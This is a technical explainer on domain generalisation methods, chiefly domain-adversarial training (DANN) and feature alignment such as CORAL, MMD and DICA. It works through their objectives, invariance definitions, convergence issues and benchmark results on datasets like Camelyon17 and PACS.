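# Domain-adversarial training and feature alignment for domain generalisation: what each asks a model to ignore

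## Learning from several domains to predict in a new one

Domain generalisation means training a machine-learning model on data from several sources, such as hospitals, cameras or styles of drawing, so that it predicts well on data from a new source. Most machine learning assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, and a model can lose much of its accuracy when they don't. Two families of methods try to prevent this loss by changing a neural network's features, the list of numbers it computes from an input before making a prediction. Domain-adversarial training adjusts the features until a second network can no longer identify an input's source from them. Feature alignment penalises differences between sources in chosen statistics of the features, such as their averages. Both rely on the hope that features that don't distinguish the training sources will also be useful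 for prediction in a new one.

Tumour detection is a good example. To find breast cancer that has spread, pathologists examine thin slices of lymph node under a microscope. Laboratories dye the tissue first, and the results look different across hospitals. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of such shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) took 50 annotated slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, and cut them into small square patches. They trained an image network on patches from three hospitals to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. They used a fourth hospital to choose the network's settings and when to stop training, and tested it on the fifth, chosen because its patches looked least like the others.

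The network classified 93.2% of new patches from the training slides correctly, compared with 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, where guessing would score 50%. To test whether the fifth hospital's tissue was simply harder to read, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so unfamiliarity accounts for a good part of the drop. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a new run of much the same recipe, with accuracy of 96.6% at the training hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two.

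Pretraining large networks on big slide collections has not removed this difficulty. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises results from De Jong and colleagues, who could predict the medical centre with 93–99% accuracy for nine of the ten public pathology models they examined. This need not matter if the centre is unrelated to the diagnosis, but *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) reports that accuracy on whole slides fell consistently as the correlation between centre and label grew stronger.

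Each hospital here is a domain, meaning a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, a survey by Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), defines domain generalisation as using labelled data from several training domains, whose joint distributions all differ, to find the predictor with the lowest error on an unseen domain. The learner has no data from the unseen domain until testing.

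Domain adaptation is an easier problem because the learner also gets unlabelled data from the test domain. The 50 slides come from the original Camelyon17 collection, which holds another 950 from the same hospitals without tumour annotations. An adaptation method could use the fifth hospital's unannotated slides to learn what its dye looks like. A domain generalisation method can only compare the training hospitals with one another, so it needs an assumption about how they relate to the fifth. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) state in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that every algorithm assumes some kind of invariance across domains, and that this assumption is untestable.

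### The common objective

The baseline is plain training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools the training data, ignores which domain each example came from and minimises the average error. Pooling can discard useful information. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine photographs of cows from two countries, with green pasture behind the cow 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The change from 80% to 90% is evidence that the link between cows and grass is accidental, but this evidence is lost when the two sets are shuffled together.

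Methods that do use the domain labels usually start by splitting the network in two. A feature extractor $g$ turns the input $x$ into a feature vector $z = g(x)$, and a classifier $f$ turns $z$ into a prediction. In a deep image network $g$ is nearly everything and $f$ is often just the last layer. Wang and colleagues give the general form of the training objective, which for $n$ pooled examples comes to

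$$\min_{f,\,g}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\Omega(g).$$

The first term is the ordinary label loss. The second, $\Omega(g)$, is a penalty that grows with the differences between the training domains' features, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much it counts relative to the label loss. At $\lambda = 0$ the formula reduces to plain training. As $\lambda$ grows, training gives up more label accuracy for smaller domain differences. In the extreme case, the feature extractor outputs the same vector for every patch. This makes the penalty zero, so only the label loss steers training away from this useless solution, in which the tumour classifier can't tell patches apart.

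The two families differ in how they compute $\Omega$. Domain-adversarial training, whose standard method is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), measures domain differences by how well an auxiliary network, the domain classifier, can predict an input's domain from its features. Feature alignment uses a formula instead. CORAL compares the features' covariances and, in domain generalisation, usually their means as well, while MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) compares averages after a richer transformation of the features. Wang and colleagues treat the two as separate families, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list CORAL and MMD as variants of DANN because all three are designed to match feature distributions across domains. This disagreement, which is mostly about labels, explains why some papers use "adversarial" and "alignment" almost interchangeably.

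In domain-adversarial training, the adversary is the domain classifier, which competes with the feature extractor only during training. Elsewhere in machine learning, "adversarial" usually refers to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model, and adversarial training means making a model resistant to them. Domain-adversarial training does not provide this resistance.

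### Three kinds of invariance

The phrase "domain-invariant features" has at least three meanings, though researchers speak as if it had one. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) sorts earlier work by the kind of invariance it pursues. In what follows, $Z$ denotes the features, $Y$ the label and $D$ the domain.

Marginal invariance means that the features, with all classes pooled, have the same distribution in every domain:

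$$P(Z \mid D=i) = P(Z \mid D=j).$$

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) use "domain-invariant" in exactly this sense in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, and basic DANN, CORAL and MMD are all meant to produce this property. In the hospital case, it would mean that a set of feature vectors from one hospital is statistically indistinguishable from a set from another.

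Class-conditional invariance makes the same demand within each class. Tumour patches must have the same feature distribution in every hospital, and so must normal patches:

$$P(Z \mid Y=y,\, D=i) = P(Z \mid Y=y,\, D=j)\quad\text{for every class } y.$$

The last property concerns the rule that leads from features to labels. It requires that a given feature vector imply the same probability of tumour wherever it turns up:

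$$P(Y \mid Z=z,\, D=i) = P(Y \mid Z=z,\, D=j).$$

This is the aim of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, which looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. For the usual losses, though, a shared optimal classifier guarantees only that the average label given the features agrees across domains, and only for feature values the domains share. For a yes-or-no label, the average is the probability of a yes, so if the averages agree, the label distributions do too.

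A test problem that Arjovsky and colleagues built, Colored MNIST, shows how far apart these properties can lie. It starts from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Images of 0 to 4 get label 0 and images of 5 to 9 get label 1, after which a random quarter of the labels flip, so that the shape of the digit predicts the label with 75% accuracy and no better. Then comes colour. Images with label 1 are red and images with label 0 green, except for a fraction with the colours swapped. That fraction is 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test domain. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, with both labels equally common. The probabilities are then easy to write down:

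| Probability | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image is red | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| An image with label 1 is red | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A red image has label 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| An image of 5–9 has label 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Suppose the network's only feature is colour. As the first row shows, marginal invariance then holds perfectly, even in the unseen domain, so no domain classifier could do better than chance on this feature and no statistical comparison of the pooled features would find a difference. But the relationship between colour and label changes between the training domains and reverses in the unseen one, so a model that labels red images 1 is right 80% and 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test.

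A strict marginal penalty would penalise a network that used both the colour and shape bits, because they agree in 65% of images in the first domain and 70% in the second. Using either bit alone would incur no penalty, but colour gives an average training accuracy of 85%, compared with 75% for shape. Training with a very large $\lambda$ would therefore favour colour, the feature the network should ignore. A class-conditional penalty would at least detect that colour agrees with the label at different rates in the two domains, 0.8 and 0.9.

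The converse failure is just as easy to construct. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a quantity that causes the label, up to some noise, and whose spread differs between domains. The best formula for predicting the label from that quantity is the same in every domain, so the model should use it. Requiring marginal invariance would rule it out in its original form because its spread varies.

When class frequencies are equal across domains, class-conditional invariance is the strongest of the three properties because it implies the other two. Marginal invariance follows from averaging over the classes, and the common label rule follows from Bayes' rule. The Camelyon17 benchmark has equal class frequencies because Koh and colleagues balanced tumour and normal patches within each hospital. In practice, class frequencies differ between hospitals because some see older or sicker patients than others.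 Under such label shift, class-conditional invariance no longer guarantees either of the other two properties.

*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) argues that the right property to enforce depends on the causal structure of the problem, and that enforcing the wrong distributional invariance may increase a model's dependence on spurious factors. The common label rule is not a safe default in practice either. The exact IRM problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty that checks optimality only among linear classifiers. Kamath and colleagues found two-bit problems where this replacement fails. With 10% noise on the shape bit and colour swaps of 20% and 25% in training, the penalty version's squared loss in a domain with colour reversed was 0.38, against 0.28 for plain training and 0.18 for exact IRM.

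### The datasets

Eight image datasets recur in the experiments. The first seven listed below make up the initial release of DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, and the last is the hospital data from Koh and colleagues.

| Dataset | Task | Domains | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Ten handwritten digits | Six rotation angles, 0° to 75° | 70,000 |
| Colored MNIST | Two groups of digits, with noisy labels | Three strengths of the link between colour and label | 70,000 |
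| VLCS | Five classes of photographs | Four older photo collections | 10,729 |
| PACS | Seven classes | Photos, art, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 |
| Office-Home | 65 classes | Art, clip art, product images, real-world images | 15,588 |
| Terra Incognita | Ten classes of wild-animal photos | Four camera-trap locations | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | 345 classes | Six styles, from quick drawings to real images | 586,575 |
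| Camelyon17 | Tumour or no tumour | Five hospitals | 455,954 |

In DomainBed, each domain takes a turn as the unseen one while the model trains on the rest. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in six of the seven datasets, the domain changes what the images look like but probably gives no information about which label fits them, whereas in Colored MNIST it changes the relation between image and label. A method can therefore do well on PACS and fail on Colored MNIST, or the reverse.

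It is unclear how well either kind of success predicts performance in deployment. Koh and colleagues built their benchmark partly because artificial colours and jumps from cartoons to photographs do not generally resemble the shifts in real use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz criticise their own suite on similar grounds, arguing that the easiest way to classify cartoons in practice would be to collect a small labelled set of them.

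## Training features against a domain classifier

Domain-adversarial training began as a method for domain adaptation. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, looked for features that predict the label well and the domain badly. This aim came from an error bound covered in the section on theory. They used a domain classifier to compare the features of the labelled domain with those of the test domain. If a well-trained classifier does no better than chance, the two sets of features must be very similar.

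Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) developed the method further in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* and named it DANN. Its benefit varied widely between tasks. When they trained on computer-generated numbers and tested on photographed house numbers, DANN closed almost 80% of the gap between a network that had seen no photographs and one trained on labelled photographs. On Amazon reviews, across twelve pairs of product categories, it averaged only 0.2 percentage points higher accuracy than the same kind of network without a domain classifier. Researchers still use the method for adaptation. Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026) compared seven techniques in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* and found that domain-adversarial training and MMD gave the most consistent gains.

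All of these experiments used unlabelled data from the test domain. To use DANN for an unseen domain, researchers give the domain classifier one output per training domain and count every training example in both the label loss and the domain loss. This requires little new code, but it greatly changes what the method can guarantee, because training no longer acts directly on the test domain's features. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, went back to the original error bound and concluded that this use of DANN "may not be as straightforward as it seems".

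### One training step

Suppose the data come from the three training hospitals of Camelyon17. The network consists of the feature extractor $g$, the tumour classifier $f$ and the domain classifier $h$. Each step starts with a batch of patches from all three hospitals:

1. The feature extractor turns each patch into a feature vector $z$. From $z$, $f$ computes the probability of tumour, and $h$ computes three probabilities, one per hospital.
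2. The label loss $L_y$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that $f$ gave to the correct label, averaged over the batch. The domain loss $L_d$ is the same quantity for $h$ and the correct hospital. If $h$ outputs one third for every hospital, $L_d = \log 3 \approx 1.10$.
3. Backpropagation works backwards from the two losses and computes their gradients, which show how each loss would change with each weight. The optimiser adjusts $f$ to lower the label loss and $h$ to lower the domain loss.
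4. The weights of $g$ affect both losses. The optimiser adjusts them to lower the label loss and raise the domain loss.

With learning rate $\mu$ and weights $\theta$, the updates are

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\,\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_f},\qquad
\theta_h \leftarrow \theta_h - \mu\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_h},\qquad
\theta_g \leftarrow \theta_g - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_g} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_g}\right).$$

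The minus sign before $\lambda$ is what makes the method adversarial. With a plus sign, $g$ would learn to make the hospitals easier to tell apart. Standard software only does ordinary gradient descent, so Ganin and Lempitsky produced the minus sign with a gradient reversal layer, which they placed between $g$ and $h$. On the forward pass it returns its input unchanged. On the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$. It has no weights of its own, and a few lines of code are enough to add it to almost any network. (Ganin and colleagues put $\lambda$ in the loss instead and multiply by $-1$ in the layer. Their printed formula for the combined objective has an extra minus sign, which would undo the reversal; the formula in the 2014 paper is correct.)

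Suppose one feature measures how purple a patch is, and raising it slightly lowers the label loss at a rate of 0.2 and the domain loss at a rate of 0.5. The feature helps to find tumours but reveals even more about the hospital. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the combined gradient is $-0.2 + 0.05 = -0.15$, so the step strengthens the feature. At $\lambda = 1$, it is $-0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3$, so the step weakens the feature. The method cannot separate the part of "purple" that indicates tumour from the part that indicates the hospital unless $g$ finds another feature that does.

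The whole procedure looks for a solution of

$$\min_{f,\,g}\;\max_{h}\;\; L_y(f,g) - \lambda\,L_d(g,h).$$

Because the domain loss has a minus sign, maximising over $h$ makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible. The penalty in the previous section's general objective is therefore $\Omega(g) = -\min_h L_d(g,h)$, which is large when the best domain classifier has a low loss. The domain classifier isn't used after training, so DANN needs no extra computation at test time.

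Early in training the domain classifier is close to random, and its gradients are mostly noise. For this reason Ganin and colleagues raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1:

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}} - 1,$$

where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. The weight reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through. They applied this schedule only to the feature extractor, so the domain classifier learned at full speed from the start. They did not tune it, and it has become the usual choice.

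Moore, Leijser and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization*, used the same schedule for an unseen domain. They trained a network on adult brain scans to reconstruct images from incomplete magnetic resonance measurements, then tested it on 30 scans of newborns. Grey and white matter have the opposite contrast in newborns, so they made a second training domain by inverting that contrast in the adult scans, and trained a domain classifier to tell original from altered scans. With a quarter of the measurements, adding the classifier raised the structural similarity to the true newborn images from 0.895 to 0.924, where 1 is perfect. With an eighth, it rose from 0.814 to 0.848, although a second measure, based on pixel errors, fell slightly. Adult reconstructions got worse, with the second measure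 dropping from 38.4 to 35.3 decibels at a quarter of the measurements. Moore and colleagues also relied on knowing how newborn scans differ from adult ones to build the second domain, and most users of domain generalisation don't have such knowledge of their unseen domain.

### What the game minimises

Li, Tian and colleagues, in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, worked out in 2018 what the domain term does when there are $C$ training domains. Let $p_m(z)$ be the density of the features in domain $m$, and $h_m(z)$ the probability that the domain classifier assigns to domain $m$. If every domain counts equally, training the domain classifier maximises

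$$V(g,h) = \sum_{m=1}^{C}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_m}\log h_m(z) = \int \sum_{m=1}^{C} p_m(z)\log h_m(z)\,dz,$$

which is $-C$ times the average domain loss.

Hold $g$ fixed and suppose that $h$ can be any function at all. Its outputs can then take their best values separately at every $z$, provided that they sum to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ for this constraint, setting the derivative with respect to $h_m$ to zero gives $p_m(z)/h_m(z) + \nu = 0$, so each output is proportional to the density of its domain. Making the outputs sum to 1 gives

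$$h_m^*(z) = \frac{p_m(z)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k(z)}.$$

For a given feature vector, the best domain classifier outputs each domain's share of the total density at that point. If the vector is twice as common in hospital 1 as in either of the other two, the outputs are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

Now put this back into $V$. Write $\bar p = \frac{1}{C}\sum_k p_k$ for the average of the densities, so that the denominator equals $C\bar p$:

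$$V(g,h^*) = \sum_{m=1}^{C}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_m}\log\frac{p_m(z)}{C\,\bar p(z)} = -C\log C + \sum_{m=1}^{C}\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p) = -C\log C + C\cdot\mathrm{JSD}(p_1,\dots,p_C).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ under $p$. It is never negative, and is zero only if $p$ and $q$ are equal. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of the $C$ divergences from $\bar p$. When $g$ minimises $V$, the lowest possible value is therefore $-C\log C$, and $g$ reaches it only if all $C$ feature distributions are equal, which is marginal invariance across the training domains.

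Dividing by $-C$ gives a version that is easier to interpret:

$$\min_h L_d = \log C - \mathrm{JSD}.$$

The divergence is the amount by which the best domain classifier's loss falls below that of uniform guessing. For example, a yes-or-no feature, "dark stain", might be present in 80%, 50% and 20% of patches at three hospitals. Given a dark patch, the best classifier assigns the hospitals probabilities of 53%, 33% and 13%. Its average loss is 0.97, compared with 1.10 for uniform guessing, so the divergence is 0.13. The classifier identifies the right hospital 53% of the time.

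The proof does not cover a fourth hospital. It also covers only the domain term, and the label loss normally stops training short of the minimum. It relies on three idealisations: the domain classifier can represent any function, it reaches its optimum again after every change to $g$, and it is trained on whole distributions instead of samples. Li and colleagues also apply the argument within each class, a variant covered in the section on class frequencies.

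These idealisations can conflict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training*, give the example of two samples from the same high-dimensional normal distribution. The true divergence is zero, but the divergence between the samples is almost certainly $\log 2$, the largest possible value for two domains, because a classifier free to memorise individual points can separate any two samples. Limiting the classifier solves this problem, and Zhang and colleagues show that the error then shrinks as the smallest domain's sample grows relative to the classifier's flexibility. But a limited classifier can overlook real differences between domains.

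### Information that a fresh classifier can recover

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how much a domain classifier fails to detect. They trained a network on about 160,000 tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. An adversary, serving as the domain classifier, tried to predict the writer's race (as inferred from location and wording), gender or age. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. After training, they froze the features and used them to train a new classifier with the adversary's architecture on the same tweets.

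For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy after 50 passes through the data was 49.0%, which looks like complete success. The fresh classifier reached 56.0%, and 59.7% when Elazar and Goldberg repeated the test on 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. The other combinations showed the same pattern:

| Task and hidden attribute | Fresh classifier, plain training | Fresh classifier, adversarial training | Task accuracy, plain → adversarial |
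|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the above-chance accuracy in the first row, but only about a sixth of the above-chance accuracy for gender. In every case, the adversary's accuracy had ended near 50%.

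The gap arises because the adversary and the features change together. A score of 50% means that the adversary, with its current weights, can't predict the attribute from the current features. The features might encode the attribute in a form the adversary has not yet learned to detect, then change to another form once it has. A fresh classifier trains on fixed features for as long as it needs. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the tweets fresh classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words, and suggested that such words appear too seldom in training for the adversary's gradient to change their representation much. Fresh classifiers also recovered the attributes within the adversary's own training data, so overfitting was not the explanation.

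Strengthening the adversary helped somewhat. Using five adversaries at once lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8% for race and from 58.5% to 54.1% for gender, but using two raised it to 57.4% for race. Widening the adversary's hidden layer from 300 to 8,000 units lowered accuracy for gender to 55.4% but raised it for age from 57.3% to 59.8%, slightly above the level without any adversary. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed the information completely. Elazar and Goldberg could strengthen the adversary only so far, because at $\lambda = 5$ the sentiment classifier never rose above chance, and with ten adversaries the main task did not train at all.

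Later evidence is thinner but supports the same conclusion. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that logistic regression, a simple classifier, still recovers considerable information about the attributes after adversarial training, though mostly less as the adversarial strength rises. The paper's explanation is that the adversaries have too little capacity and the attributes correlate with the prediction target. Ganin and colleagues had earlier trained new linear classifiers on DANN's features for the Amazon reviews and found the domains harder to separate than with plain training. That result is compatible with the later ones because it shows only a reduction in domain information. Two-dimensional plots of the features, which Moore and colleagues used for their brain scans, are a weaker test still, since domains that overlap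 in a plot can be easy to separate in the full feature space.

Elazar and Goldberg's results show that a domain classifier at chance level is poor evidence of invariance, and that anyone who wants to know what the features still contain has to train a new classifier afterwards. The results don't show that DANN predicts badly in new domains, because Elazar and Goldberg were concerned with fairness, where any recoverable trace of race counts as a failure. In domain generalisation, information about the hospital does harm only if the tumour classifier relies on it.

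### Why training may not settle

Ordinary training lowers a single loss, but in DANN the feature extractor and the domain classifier push the domain loss in opposite directions, so their weights can circle a solution without reaching it. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, treat the three networks as players in a game and look for an equilibrium, where no network could lower its loss by changing only its own weights. They prove that gradient descent with a reversal layer can fail to converge even to a nearby equilibrium unless the learning rate stays below a certain limit.

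A linear example with one weight $u$ in the feature extractor and one weight $v$ in the domain classifier shows where such a limit comes from. Let the equilibrium be at zero, and let each step be

$$u \leftarrow u - \mu(au + bv),\qquad v \leftarrow v - \mu(av - bu).$$

The terms with $a$ pull both weights towards zero. The terms with $b$ come from the conflict between the two networks and make the weights rotate. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $(1-\mu a)^2 + \mu^2 b^2$, where $\mu$ is the learning rate, so the weights converge only if $\mu < 2a/(a^2+b^2)$. With $a = 0.1$, this limit is 20 when there is no conflict ($b = 0$) and about 0.2 when $b = 1$.

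Acuna and colleagues replaced gradient descent with Runge–Kutta methods, which compute the gradient at one or more trial points before each step and so follow a curved path more closely. This removed the limit in their analysis. In adaptation experiments, it improved results by up to 3.5% in fewer than half the training steps. The saving in computing time is smaller, because each step needs at least two gradient computations.

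A second difficulty is that the feature extractor learns little from the domain classifier once the classifier becomes too good. Suppose there are two domains and the classifier gives the correct one a probability of 0.99. The gradient of its loss with respect to its final output, before conversion to a probability, is then only 0.01 in size, so the reversed gradient barely changes the feature extractor. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) replaces the reversal with a separate step in which the feature extractor lowers the domain loss computed with swapped domain labels. This gradient has the same direction as the reversed one, but its size is 0.99. The paper reports that this stabilised some early experiments, gives no figures, and recommends trying both versions.

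Zhang and colleagues change the domain labels. The domain classifier's target is normally 1 for the correct domain and 0 for the others. Their environment label smoothing sets the target to $\gamma$ for the correct domain and divides the remaining $1-\gamma$ equally among the others, so the domain classifier no longer gains from extreme confidence. They also smooth the labels because some images in VLCS could come from any of its four photo collections, and because, as the features of different domains become more alike, hard labels force the domain classifier to separate examples that no longer differ.

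For two domains with feature distributions $S$ and $T$, Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal smoothed domain classifier measures the divergence between the mixtures $\gamma S + (1-\gamma)T$ and $\gamma T + (1-\gamma)S$. At $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary DANN, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ the domain term vanishes. They argue that smoothing helps when $S$ and $T$ don't overlap, because the ordinary divergence is then constant at $\log 2$ and its gradient is zero whatever the value of $\lambda$. This argument is incomplete. The mixtures do overlap, but the divergence between them is also constant, at $\log 2$ minus the entropy of $(\gamma, 1-\gamma)$, so an ideal domain classifier would still provide no gradient. The benefit has to come from the way smoothing restrains real, imperfect domain classifiers. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence for this: on PACS, the gradients from the domain loss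 fluctuated less with smoothing, and in a simplified model smoothing raised the largest safe learning rate by a factor of $1/(2\gamma-1)$, or 1.25 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

Adding smoothing to DANN raised average accuracy from 52.1% to 62.1% on Rotating MNIST, which can't be the Rotated MNIST of DomainBed, where DANN already scores about 98%. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the lowest accuracy for any group rose from 61.7% to 65.9%, and on RxRx1, a genomics dataset, accuracy rose from 22.9% to 26.7%. Neither of the last two gains is much evidence of better accuracy on unseen domains, since the test groups in CivilComments also occur in training and the RxRx1 figure is for test data from the training distribution. Zhang and colleagues also report that DANN with smoothing lost little accuracy when the domain labels were random, and still beat ordinary DANN. They present this as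 robustness, but it could also mean that part of the gain doesn't come from removing domain information, because random labels contain none.

### Collapsed features and local mixing

The label loss prevents the network from giving every patch the same features, but milder forms of this collapse can remain. Zhu, Lu and colleagues looked for them on PACS in *Localized Adversarial Domain Generalization* (2022). They trained a network normally for 600 steps, then added DANN or a class-conditional variant and tracked how much space the features took up.

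Their main measure was the coding rate, roughly the number of bits needed to store the features to a given precision $\epsilon$. For $n$ feature vectors of dimension $d$, stacked as the rows of a matrix $H$, it is

$$R(H) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\!\Big(I + \frac{d}{n\epsilon^2}H^\top H\Big).$$

For vectors of length 1 in 100 dimensions with $\epsilon^2 = 0.5$, the coding rate is about 79 bits if they spread evenly in all directions and about 4 bits if they are identical. Zhu and colleagues also computed this rate within each class, and measured the average similarity of each feature vector to its nearest neighbours. All three measures stayed level under plain training and dropped sharply once adversarial training began. The drop in similarity is odd, because crowding should make neighbours more similar, but the two coding rates clearly indicate a loss of variety. Some loss is intended, because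 adversarial training is meant to remove features that identify the domain, but the drop alone doesn't show whether useful features were lost too.

Plots of the features showed another weakness of DANN. Plain training had already grouped PACS images by class, whatever their domain, so the large differences between domains that DANN is designed to remove were mostly absent. Each class still contained small clusters of images from one domain, and DANN left many of these in place.

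To prevent collapse, Zhu and colleagues add a penalty when a batch's coding rate moves away from its running average. To address the small clusters, they use a local domain classifier, which predicts an image's domain from the domains of its nearest neighbours in the batch. If the prediction succeeds, the neighbourhood is not well mixed. They train the feature extractor so that the predicted domain probabilities around every image match the proportions in the whole batch. Simply maximising the classifier's loss could leave the domains only partly mixed. With four domains, for example, the features could merge the first with the second and the third with the fourth, but keep the two pairs separate.

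On Camelyon17, with ten runs per method, the accuracies at the unseen hospital were as follows:

| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 70.3% | 6.4 |
| DANN | 65.6% | 6.7 |
| DANN with coding-rate penalty | 73.8% | 7.9 |
| Local method without coding-rate penalty | 68.8% | 5.4 |
| Full local method | 76.5% | 7.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from preventing collapse. The coding-rate penalty alone adds 8.2 points to DANN, about 2.5 standard errors, while local mixing alone adds 3.2, which could be chance. The full method's lead over plain training is about two standard errors. On PovertyMap, a satellite-image task, the penalty raised DANN's correlation with the true values in the worst group only from 0.45 to 0.47, well within the spread between runs. On PACS, Zhu, Lu and colleagues report in *Supplementary Material for Localized Adversarial Domain Generalization*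 that the full method reached 85.9%, compared with 83.6% for DANN and 85.5% for plain training, so it recovered the accuracy DANN had lost but beat plain training by only 0.4 points.

The supplement also describes much less collapse on iWildCam, a dataset of animal photographs from 323 camera traps, each of which is a domain. Zhu and colleagues attribute the milder collapse to the domain classifier, which is hard to train with so many domains and therefore has little influence on the features. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they skipped the 600 steps of plain training in this experiment, so it differs from the PACS experiment in more than the number of domains. DANN still did worse than plain training on iWildCam's unseen cameras, with an F1 score, which balances missed animals against false identifications, of 27.9 compared with 31.0.

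## Matching the means, covariances and kernel embeddings of features

Feature alignment replaces the domain classifier with a formula, so all parts of the network lower the same total loss, and the circling that can occur in DANN doesn't arise. But the designer has to decide in advance which differences the formula measures, whereas a domain classifier learns them during training.

### Domain-invariant component analysis

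Researchers aligned domains this way before applying the approach to deep networks. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, wanted to use labelled cells from earlier patients to identify a type of blood cell in new ones. Each patient is a domain, because cell measurements vary between patients for biological and technical reasons. Their method, domain-invariant component analysis (DICA), looks for a few new features that differ little between patients but still predict the label.

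To compare patients, they use kernel mean embeddings. A kernel $k(x,x')$ scores the similarity of two inputs. The most common one is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the bandwidth $\sigma$. Behind every such kernel is a map $\varphi$ into a space of many, often infinitely many, dimensions, where $k(x,x')$ is the inner product of $\varphi(x)$ and $\varphi(x')$. The mean embedding $\mu_i$ of domain $i$ is the average of $\varphi(x)$ over that domain. Nobody has to compute $\varphi$, because the inner product of two embeddings is simply the average similarity $G_{ij}$ between an input from domain $i$ and an input from domain $j$.

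DICA measures how much $C$ domains differ by the variance of their embeddings around the average embedding $\bar\mu$:

$$\mathbb{V} = \frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\|\mu_i-\bar\mu\|^2 = \frac1C\sum_{i} G_{ii} - \frac1{C^2}\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}.$$

For example, the average similarity might be 0.6 between cells of the same patient and 0.5 between cells of different patients. With three patients, the variance is $0.6 - (3\times0.6+6\times0.5)/9 \approx 0.067$.

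Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities between all $n$ pooled training inputs, $L$ the same matrix for their labels, and $Q$ a matrix of fixed weights for which $\mathrm{tr}(KQ)$ estimates $\mathbb{V}$. Each column of a matrix $B$ defines one new feature as a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. DICA chooses $B$ to solve

$$\max_B\;\frac{\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big(B^\top L(L+n\varepsilon I)^{-1}K^2B\big)}{\mathrm{tr}\big(B^\top KQKB + B^\top KB\big)}.$$

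The numerator is large when the new features retain the relation between inputs and labels, and $\varepsilon$ is a smoothing constant. In the denominator, the first term is the variance between domains after the transformation, and the second penalises complicated transformations. The solution consists of the leading eigenvectors of a matrix problem, so a single calculation replaces adversarial training. But $K$ has $n^2$ entries, which is ten billion for 100,000 images.

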